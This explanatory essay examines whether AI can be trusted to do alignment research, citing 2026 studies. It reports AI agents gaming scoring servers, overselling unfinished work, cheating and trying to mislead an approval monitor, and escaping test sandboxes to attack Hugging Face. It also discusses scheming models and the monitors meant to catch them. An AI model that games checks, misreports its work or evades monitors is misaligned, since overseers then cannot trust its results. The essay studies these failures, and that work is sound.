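Passing an audit also doesn't mean the research is right. In the paper's other invented case, a model's score on one test differs by six points from what the team expected. An engineer repeats the test on another machine, gets a normal score and reports only that one. When the auditor asks, the engineer can list three possible causes but doesn't know which is correct, and admits having no good reason for leaving out the first result. The team passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because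 it knows exactly what it did, even though the reported score may be wrong. Bodkin and colleagues do not fail teams for errors of scientific judgment, partly so that people will not hide them.

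## When people cannot tell sound research from unsound

A team can know exactly what it did in an experiment and still draw the wrong conclusion. More time would often reveal the mistake. The argument's fourth premise is that AI will also produce research that people misjudge no matter how long they study it. Bowkis and colleagues argue for this in detail in their May 2026 paper on automated alignment.

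### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Proving a theorem is a crisp task, because experts agree on what makes a proof valid. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is a fuzzy task, because nobody can write down a complete rule for what counts as a bus. People still nearly always get it right, so an AI can learn from their answers. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise, because people's judgment of them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small, deliberately dishonest model implies about a much larger one.

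A company can reduce reviewers' random mistakes by asking more reviewers, but this doesn't correct mistakes that most reviewers share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. That is a lot of noise, but adding committees would have reduced it. More committees would not have helped nineteenth-century physicists decide whether the luminiferous aether existed. Most of them wrongly believed it did, so a larger panel would only have made that conclusion look more certain.

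Tasks with clear measures of success often include smaller tasks that require judgment. Suppose a company asks an agent to find prompts that make a new model misbehave. Although the task looks clear-cut because the model either misbehaves or doesn't, the agent must decide which kinds of misbehaviour to look for, how to build the test, how to read an ambiguous reply and what to report. Even a computer-checked proof requires some judgment. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) mention that a human reviewer caught a problem with a statement in kinetic theory that a proof checker had accepted. The statement was only trivially true, because the class of objects it referred to contained only the zero function.

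### How a convincing safety assessment could be wrong

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a company whose AI agents study how to align the next model. Together with human researchers, the agents produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps to assess its own successor. The plan only works if the first agents are not scheming, and the paper grants that they aren't. The argument then runs:

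1. Nobody can safely observe whether a powerful model would cause serious harm if it had the chance, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence.
2. Deciding what each piece of evidence implies, and what all the pieces imply together, are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.
3. Agents that learn these tasks from human judgments will also learn the flaws in those judgments, so their work will contain systematic errors that reviewers don't notice.
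4. These errors will be harder to notice than the errors in human research.
5. In most fields, later work would expose them. In alignment, the company may deploy a dangerous model first.
6. Agents therefore have to do these tasks reliably from the start, and nobody yet knows how to train them to.

Without the fifth step, this would describe an ordinary science that makes mistakes and eventually corrects them.

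An assessment can go wrong because one of its results is wrong. For example, an agent might conclude that a model is honest from a test that actually measures politeness. An assessment can also go wrong when every result is sound and its uncertainty is correctly stated, because the assessors might combine the results badly.

The sixth step is that training the agents on human feedback would not fix their judgment on hard-to-supervise tasks, because it would teach them what people approve of. A company could instead train agents on a related task with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. For example, to get agents that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest, it might train them to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests measure honesty poorly, the agents will learn to predict flawed results. The company also can't tell whether the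 skill has carried over unless it can judge the new experiments, which was the original difficulty. Scalable oversight, the other main option, might break a hard judgment into easier ones, though Bowkis and colleagues expect some of the parts to remain hard.

### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to spot

The fourth step compares AI research with human research, and the paper gives five reasons for it. One is that training rewards agents for work that people approve of. If an agent makes 100 mistakes, half obvious and half subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, they find 50 and miss 50. Once training eliminates the obvious mistakes, reviewers find only five, so the research looks ten times cleaner, but they still miss 45.

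Human researchers also write to please reviewers, so the difference is one of degree, though it may be large. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold unfinished work and left out problems on difficult tasks that were hard to check. When he asked a second copy of the model to review the work, it sometimes believed the write-up even though its instructions described the exact kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. This is one researcher's account of two models he was pushing to their limits. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but thought it very likely to persist where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it.

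AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name. A reviewer who had seen this mistake before would catch it. But models can recognise who wrote a text from clues too subtle for people to notice, so a model might recognise a test from something no reviewer would check. There is some evidence of unfamiliar mistakes in AI peer review, where Kim and colleagues found 16 recurring weaknesses in AI reviewers that human reviewers did not share, such as losing track of material spread over several files. People can learn such a list, but they may need a new one for each new model.

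The paper's third reason is that agents built from the same model, or trained on similar data, tend to make the same mistakes. The fourth is the volume of research, which is a problem even if reviewers have time to read everything. Ten papers form 45 pairs that might share a hidden assumption, and 1,000 papers form 499,500. Even checking every pair would not be enough, because some dependencies appear only when three or more results are considered together. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and notes whether they match, the two outcomes and the match are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third. An agent could pick out a few key papers for people to combine, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgment of which papers matter.

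Finally, a solution to alignment might use concepts that people don't have, or rules of thumb an AI has drawn from more data than anyone could read. This is the most speculative of the five reasons, since today's safety research is mostly written in familiar terms. Gusev and Bernal Neira may have met a similar problem in other fields. They had groups of agents work on optimisation theory and several physical sciences, and within weeks had more results than they could review in months. They write that they lack the time to decide which results to trust and, for some, "perhaps the ability".

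Some research is hard to judge only because reviewers see too little of it. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study of hidden methodological failures in AI-written research. Audits that used only the finished paper were right 53.7% of the time on a balanced set of cases, which is close to chance. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when the audits also used records of how the AI had done the work. Part of the difficulty may therefore come from what the format of a scientific paper leaves out, rather than from limits of human judgment. Records would not help reviewers assess an argument that nobody can follow or question an assumption that everyone shares.

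### Ten tests that share a flaw

Suppose a company runs ten tests on a scheming model, and each test has a 10% chance of missing the scheming. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that makes them all miss. Perhaps they all assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. The chance that *n* tests all miss the fault is then

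0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1^*n*

| Number of tests | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.0% |

After the third test, further tests of the same kind add almost nothing. An assessor who treated all ten tests as independent would underestimate the chance of a miss by a factor of 500 million, even if every test worked as described.

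The same error affects the final verdict. Suppose the assessors start with a 20% suspicion that the model is scheming, and an honest model would always pass. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce that suspicion to about one in 40 billion. With the possible shared flaw, it falls only to about 1.2%. The tests were still worth running, but a company that would readily accept a risk of one in 40 billion might want to discuss a risk of 1.2%.

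Assessors can allow for a shared flaw once they know about it. The 5% represents flaws that nobody has thought of, so any figure is a guess. It can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would be wrong at the same time.

Researchers have measured how often AI systems make the same mistakes, at least on simpler tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. Each model was wrong about a third of the time. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one pair, but they were all wrong on 51. When all nine agreed, they were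 right 91% of the time.

A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

votes. Kohli found a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. However many similar models joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6. Many of the sentence pairs were ones that people also disagreed about, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But differences in difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

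Better models do not seem to solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Together they were worth only about 1.4 independent votes, even though they came from three different companies. Adding weaker models to a larger group of frontier models doubled the number of independent votes the group was worth, because the weaker models made different mistakes.

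Choosing between two answers is very different from assessing a body of research. Kim and colleagues studied a closer task by having 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. This suggests that a second AI reviewer adds fewer new criticisms than a second person would, although some overlap is expected because two good reviewers should both notice a glaring fault. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human had raised, so AI reviewers and people together should miss less than either alone.

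### Why capabilities research could pull ahead

A wrong judgment in capabilities research usually shows up in a benchmark score. If a team wrongly decides that training on failed attempts helps a model with long proofs, a benchmark will show that the next model is no better at long proofs. But if a team wrongly decides that a certain test detects dishonesty, the next model's passing the test won't reveal the mistake, because the model would also have passed if the team had been right.

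In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, Griffin (2026) explains the difference in terms of safe feedback. A company that wants an AI to make money can train it first on a simulated trading account, then on a real one, and eventually by having it run a business. Each step is riskier and more informative than the last, but the company could probably try again even if the final one failed. Alignment has no equivalent of that final step, and the safe alternatives, such as asking people whether research looks good, may not measure the right thing.

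The difference matters because alignment work needs to be ready before the model it is meant for. Suppose a new model takes 12 months to build and its alignment work takes 10, so the alignment work is ready two months early. If AI then makes capabilities research ten times as fast and alignment research three times as fast, the model takes about five weeks and the alignment work takes more than three months. The alignment work is now about two months late, even though it takes a third as long as before. Griffin cautions that progress in the two fields has no common unit, and that what counts is whether researchers solve alignment for a given level of capability before that level arrives.

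But capability can also be hard to measure, as when a research direction takes years to prove right or wrong. Joe Carlsmith adds in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that reward hacking already spoils the coding work that capabilities research depends on. An AI that flatters its users might also repeat a company's misconceptions when helping it plan how to build advanced AI, and the plan would fail. Companies that want AI to design products or cure diseases face similar problems, so they have strong commercial reasons to find better ways of judging fuzzy work. Alignment researchers could use those methods too.

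Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it, which describes the difference better than simply dividing it into capabilities and alignment research. Some research aims to raise a number. Some is normal science, where people interpret experiments and test the interpretation with further experiments. The rest is conceptual research, such as working out how a future system might go wrong, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. Capabilities research has a lot of the first kind and some of the second, while alignment research has some of all three. For instance, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten failures that benchmarks can score, chosen so that less would depend on human judgment. Alignment experiments often need less computing power than capabilities experiments, so some alignment research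 could move faster.

The asymmetry is therefore weaker than it would be if capabilities were always measurable and alignment never were, but some of it remains. A hard-to-measure capability usually has measurable consequences eventually. In Griffin's example, nobody can score a document about company culture, but its effects may eventually appear in profits. A company that follows a bad capabilities plan wastes a training run and tries again, but it may not get a second attempt after a bad safety assessment. Carlsmith also worries that companies might automate capabilities research first and learn to judge fuzzier work only late in an intelligence explosion, when little time is left.

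### Objections from ordinary science

Science has progressed even though people have always been poor judges of research. Physicists abandoned the aether after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but credit the progress to repeated testing rather than to anyone's judgment. Where testing is hard, as in psychology, scientists correct their errors less well.

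Human alignment research has the same weaknesses, so it may seem unfair to hold AI to a higher standard. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in a manuscript. Large replication projects reproduced 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. AI reviewers can do well by comparison. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best AI system caught 71. In Kim and colleagues' study, the scientists rated 60% of one AI reviewer's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper.

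These results seriously challenge the idea that automation must make research less reliable. An AI that wrote papers no better than a person's, but reviewed them as well as these systems do, might leave fewer errors. But Litvak planted errors that he already knew to be errors, and he did not count false alarms. Together the systems caught 93 of the planted errors. The seven they missed were omissions, where he had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. The worst fault in a safety assessment could also be an omission, such as a test that nobody thought to run.

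Carlsmith also replies that people judge a colleague's work partly by its content and partly by evidence, usually good, that the colleague is trying to get it right. A reviewer can reasonably trust a detailed and consistent argument if its author would have struggled to invent it for a false conclusion. The same argument deserves less trust when it comes from an AI that can produce convincing detail as easily for a false conclusion as for a true one.

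Jan Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to judge than to produce. If so, people could supervise researchers more capable than themselves, much as someone who could never write a great novel can recognise one. Judging is plainly easier than producing for many tasks with clear criteria for success, but this is less clear for conceptual alignment research. As Carlsmith notes, the people who know that field best still disagree about which existing work is good, which would be odd if the work were easy to judge.

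### Whether limited deployment would reveal the error

A company could release a new model to a few users, watch it closely and withdraw it if anything went wrong, as engineers do with many products. If the model did no serious harm in a million independent trials, the company could be about 95% confident that the rate of harm was below three in a million, but only if the model would face the same situations later as it did in the trials. A model that misbehaves only when it has a real chance of gaining power would behave well in trials where it had no such chance.

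Correcting the faults that do appear can also make matters worse. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an earlier essay, imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard, which gives them an incentive to hide errors instead of fixing them. A company that kept adjusting its model until the warnings stopped could likewise leave the cause of those warnings unchanged.

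Bowkis and colleagues therefore conclude that alignment researchers can't rely on trial and error. Their case is strongest for scheming, because a scheming model has a reason to behave well while people are watching. It is weaker for other kinds of misalignment, because a model that exaggerates its results or takes forbidden shortcuts will often do so in ordinary use, where the damage is limited and developers can learn from the failures.

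In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environments and reached the internet. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, investigators found about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As the optimists would expect, people found the failure and could respond to it. But it also showed that a trial meant to be contained may not be, which would matter much more with a more capable system.

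The claim is also weaker if AI improves in small steps. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each model is only slightly more capable than the one before. A flaw in the company's methods might then first appear in a model too weak to do irreversible harm. To be fatal, the flaw would have to stay hidden in every earlier model and then cause harm in one that people could no longer stop. That could happen, particularly if automated research made the steps larger or left less time between them, but Bowkis and colleagues don't show that it usually would.

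Carlsmith questions whether being unable to run the decisive test means that nobody can predict its result. People can be confident that a friend won't stab them with a kitchen knife before they have ever handed him one, because they know how he behaves in other situations and have no reason to think a knife would change him. Whether similar confidence is possible with AI depends on how much a real opportunity to seize power would differ from the situations the model encountered in testing. Carlsmith agrees that a model could distort the evidence by behaving well on purpose, which is why he considers detecting scheming so important.

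Nobody knows how many errors survive review in alignment research, because researchers can count only the errors they find. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Litvak did something similar with errors inside individual papers. A harder version of the experiment would hide one false assumption across the whole collection, so that every paper looked sound when read alone.

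## Two experiments in which AI did alignment research

In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which Claude agents did alignment research, from proposing ideas to running the experiments. In both, the agents outscored the people they were compared with. The researchers chose tasks where a program could score every attempt, so neither study covers the hard-to-supervise work that most worries Bowkis and colleagues. The studies do show what people still had to check when a score was available.

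### A weak teacher and a strong student

People who train an AI system more capable than themselves will have to train it with judgments worse than its own. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem in which a weak AI model takes the place of the people. The weak model labels data, a stronger model learns from the labels, and researchers look for a training method that makes the stronger model perform better than the weak one.

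In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The student model was eight times the size of the teacher, and the main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies.

The agents tried to raise a score called performance gap recovered (PGR), which compares three models. EleutherAI, a research group that has worked on the same problem, calls them the weak supervisor, the strong student that learns from the supervisor's labels, and the strong ceiling, a copy of the larger model trained on the correct labels. In terms of their accuracy on test questions,

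PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time has a PGR of 0.5. A student as accurate as its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000. With the accuracies in the example, the best human-tuned student would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' student 79.4%.

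Each agent had its own isolated workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and access to a server that scored its answers to the test questions. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. These separate directions helped a lot. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that agents without them soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. Agents also did worse with a fixed workflow, because they could no longer try an idea on a small scale before committing to a full experiment.

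The comparison with people is uneven. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and these two were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. *Takes on automating alignment*, a commentary on the study, suggests that people could have won if they had run as many experiments. That may be true, but agents cost $22 an hour, and a company can quickly add a hundred more.

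### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding tasks in which models had to judge whether a solution was correct, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The better method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It depended on the student's own guesses before training, which were poor for code.

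A trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, produced a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* made this its main point, but the trial was small. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested on the production model. They also tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences, and suspect that a better one might have worked.

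None of this was visible in the score. People found out by trying the method on another model, which took some time but did no harm. The same check would be much harder for a method meant to prevent scheming, because a failure might look exactly like a success.

### How the agents gamed the score

On the mathematics data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and had the student choose it, ignoring the teacher. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped them by the AI model that wrote them and worked out which groups had more correct programs. These are sensible ways to get the right answer, but they don't show anything about learning from a weak teacher, so the researchers used only the chat data for the main search.

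Agents also exploited the scoring server. Every question had two possible answers, so they could change one answer, resubmit and see whether the score went up. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about. In an extreme case, an agent trained models from many random starting points, kept the one with the luckiest score and used it to train the next generation.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When they patched the set-up, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work, because with a looser limit the agents spaced their submissions more carefully. Harder test questions in the same field did not expose the shortcuts, since the shortcuts worked on those too.

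Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. Anyone who knows the purpose of the task can see that running the code defeats it, but doing so raises the score. So even though the problem was chosen for its clear measure of success, the researchers had to check how the agents had earned their points. The report gives no estimate of how many tricks they missed.

### The worry about "alien science"

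Most of the agents' ideas were simple, but the paper calls a few of them alien, meaning that people would probably not have thought of them. Its example is Overlap Density, a method that scored 0.75. The method keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the strong model's internal representation of the data. A training example ranks higher if, for instance, its neighbours in that representation have the same label.

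A person can follow that explanation, and Wen and colleagues write that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with the solutions would have. They do not expect this to last. They think that if developers reward agents only for results, ideas that are hard to verify will eventually appear, and science would then be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". They suggest training agents to keep their work understandable to people. Anthropic adds that ideas might also be corrupted in ways people struggle to notice.

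The remark about time is the most encouraging one in the study for anyone worried about oversight, but also one of the least supported. The authors give no timings, and they probably studied the winning methods much more closely than the rest of the 800 hours. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three case studies at the organisation Arcadia Impact, is less encouraging. It reports that each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and that researchers who read the logs often came away with wrong impressions. Both accounts can be right, because a winning method may be easy to understand even if it is very hard to reconstruct how the agents arrived at it, including what they tried and dropped without mention.

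### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

The August study, by Chen and colleagues, used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a much stricter set-up. The agents worked on ten alignment failures, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents had up to 48 hours to find ways to train a small open model to behave better. Each method got about 30 minutes on one chip.

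Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, a method closed some fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, and the researchers calculated that fraction. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* fractions. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If it closes none of the gap on the third, its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore could not score well by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

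Several other rules made cheating harder:

- The agents submitted a trained model and got back only overall scores, so they could no longer flip single answers as in April.
- Another benchmark for each failure stayed hidden, in files that only the scoring program could open.
- Before training, the agent had to write a short paper explaining the method and its reasons. Nobody could change the paper once the results were in, which prevented the agent from inventing a better rationale afterwards.
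- An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. A second monitor checked that the paper described what the code did.

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also tested these methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke another into misbehaving. The trained models scored better than the untrained ones for almost every combination of failure and conversation length (one, three or five turns).

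### Agents against 28 researchers

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The table's figures come from the first version of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The human figures are generous because they include ideas that failed a check on the model's general abilities.

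| Failure | Human ideas | Gap closed by best human idea | Gap closed by agents' best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 68% | 82% |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23% | 41% |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 15% | 79% |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 96% |

The agents beat the best human idea every time, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the human researchers never saw a score. A researcher whose idea worked on two benchmarks but failed on the third got zero and could not fix it, while an agent in the same position could try again within the hour.

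The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top score would be about 13 points too high. An error of that size would account for most of the agents' lead on deception, but not for their lead on jailbreaks. Anthropic's announcement also compares 85% for the agents on deception with 20% for people, but the 85% averages the best results of several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas.

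Chen and colleagues accept most of this and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them. The price makes this attractive, since five agents at $4 an hour each cost $960 for 48 hours, not counting the chips for training, whereas a single human idea cost up to $1,200.

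### Human direction made no difference

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people could help by telling the agents where to begin. They started 30 runs from one of the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. In a further test on jailbreaks, they gave each of the five agents a different human idea. These agents explored more widely at first, but within about 20 methods they had converged as much as the rest.

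This seems to conflict with the April experiment, in which different starting directions helped a great deal. One possible explanation is that the August agents began with a literature survey compiled by four other agents, so they had plenty of directions to choose from. They could also drop the human idea once they had given it a fair try.

The agents still needed people, who decided which ten failures to study, selected the benchmarks and wrote the rules. The result covers only the choice of a training method, the part of the work where an agent can find out within an hour whether it chose well.

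The agents in the August experiment mostly refined known techniques, which should make their work easier for people to review. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on published research. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without it.

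### What a rising score was worth

The study's appendices contain some of its most useful results for oversight. In one test, the agents had only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model is processing. Their winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. Three similar tests on jailbreaks gave much the same result. The agents had learned to satisfy the one measure they were given, and their score on it didn't show how poorly their methods worked on other benchmarks.

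Even with several benchmarks, the later gains may have reflected little real improvement. Chen and colleagues ran Petri on four methods from different points in the deception ranking. The untrained model scored 7.5 (lower is safer), a mid-ranked method scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. The pattern for prompt injection was similar, with nearly all the improvement in the lower half of the ranking. With so few methods tested, they cannot tell whether the gains stopped or only slowed.

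The check on general abilities could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. The reported methods made all ten models worse at following instructions, by between 9.5 and 12 points on five of the failures.

Agents also found that a model looks safer when it refuses more requests. In two week-long runs on larger models, the agents worked on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, and the researchers rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests more often. On the smaller of the two models, the best accepted method scored 22 and the best rejected one scored 48. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 had failed the refusal check. That check existed because someone had anticipated the problem, whereas in April nobody had foreseen any of the tricks.

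### A weaker model works on a stronger one

If AI systems are to align their successors, a weaker model will have to work on a stronger one. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the safety gap with only about 2,400 training examples. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%.

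This is impressive, but it is a mild version of the problem because Sonnet 5 was nearly as capable as Opus 4.8 (they scored 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index). The 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts, measured on the same Petri audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve on. That audit covered only ten known failures, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many others. A company could reasonably use such a method to save work, but it would be reckless to treat the result as evidence that a weaker model can be trusted to align a much stronger one.

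### Attempts to cheat

After each run, an AI monitor searched the agents' records, including their written reasoning, for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor that approved methods in advance (some cases fell into more than one group). One agent planned to describe a forbidden technique in more general terms and wrote, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three in its ranking, and the study reports none of the 39 as results.

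The true rate of cheating could be higher, since the final reviewer was the same model as the agents and may share their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. It warns that future models might not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### The change of title

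The study first appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later preprint, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reports the same experiments. Its title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which limits the claim to failures that people already understand well enough to measure.

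The text changed in the same direction. Chen and colleagues had written on the blog that the work was comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The preprint refers instead to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance. This is more accurate, because fallible humans wrote and selected the benchmarks. They read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it, which is modest checking for benchmarks that were then used to judge more than 1,600 methods.

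### Does the score do the checking?

An optimistic reading of the two studies is that AI can speed up alignment research while people continue to check it. A more sceptical reading is that AI can do this only where there is already a score to check the results against.

The way people supervised the agents also supports the optimistic reading. People put their effort into the tests and the rules, and that effort did not grow with the number of methods, because someone had to inspect each benchmark only once, whether the agents produced 160 methods or 1,600. This is an answer to the problem of volume, at least for this kind of research. They could also read the frozen papers when they wanted to examine a particular method. The April researchers caught agents whose scores were high for the wrong reasons, so they were checking some things that the score did not measure.

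But people only had to check whether an agent had followed the rules and whether its method worked on other data, which is fairly simple. They didn't have to judge an argument that a powerful model is safe, or decide what a set of conflicting results implies, so the two studies don't weaken the sceptical reading for that kind of work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* gives that reading some support, because its agents often misunderstood the purpose of a task when a metric stood in for it.

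Another limit of the April task is that calculating the PGR requires the correct labels, both to train the ceiling model and to grade the student's answers. People supervising an AI system that surpasses them would not have those labels. Jan Leike, a co-author of the April study, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that supervising such a system would be like trying to raise a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. He also reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025, though he doubts that this has to delay automated alignment research.

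Anthropic hopes that success on crisp problems will help with fuzzier ones. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked in every field, developers could use it to train agents to judge work such as research plans. The results on coding and on Sonnet 4 suggest that no such method exists yet. Even if one did, people would need a way to check that it had worked on fuzzy tasks, which have no answer key.

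Agents could still help with fuzzy work indirectly, by leaving people more time for it. Wen and colleagues give this as a main reason for their project. Amdahl's law limits the gain, however. If half of all alignment work had a usable score and agents did that half instantly, the whole would go twice as fast, or somewhat less counting the time people spent building and checking the tests. Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the bottleneck, and AI models didn't help with evaluation design in METR's trial.

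The scores may also take longer to obtain. Chen and colleagues note that their agents could try so many methods because each took about 30 minutes to train, while more serious failures may appear only after a model has worked for days. If every method needed two days of observation, five agents would take 60 days to test 150 methods. The researchers worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities.

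## Research that can be checked without redoing it

In both of Anthropic's experiments, people could find out how well a method worked without repeating the long search that produced it. Much of the case for human oversight depends on this difference between checking an answer and finding it. If checking takes far less time and skill, people could keep up with researchers who are faster and cleverer than they are.

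Finding the factors of a number can take far more work than checking them. To find two numbers whose product is 8,633, someone with no special method would try dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and would succeed at the 24th prime, 89. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. The difference in work grows with the size of the number. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors of the 21-digit number 2^67 − 1, which are 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Trying each prime in turn would take more than ten million divisions to reach the smaller factor, but a schoolchild could multiply the two factors by hand in an afternoon.

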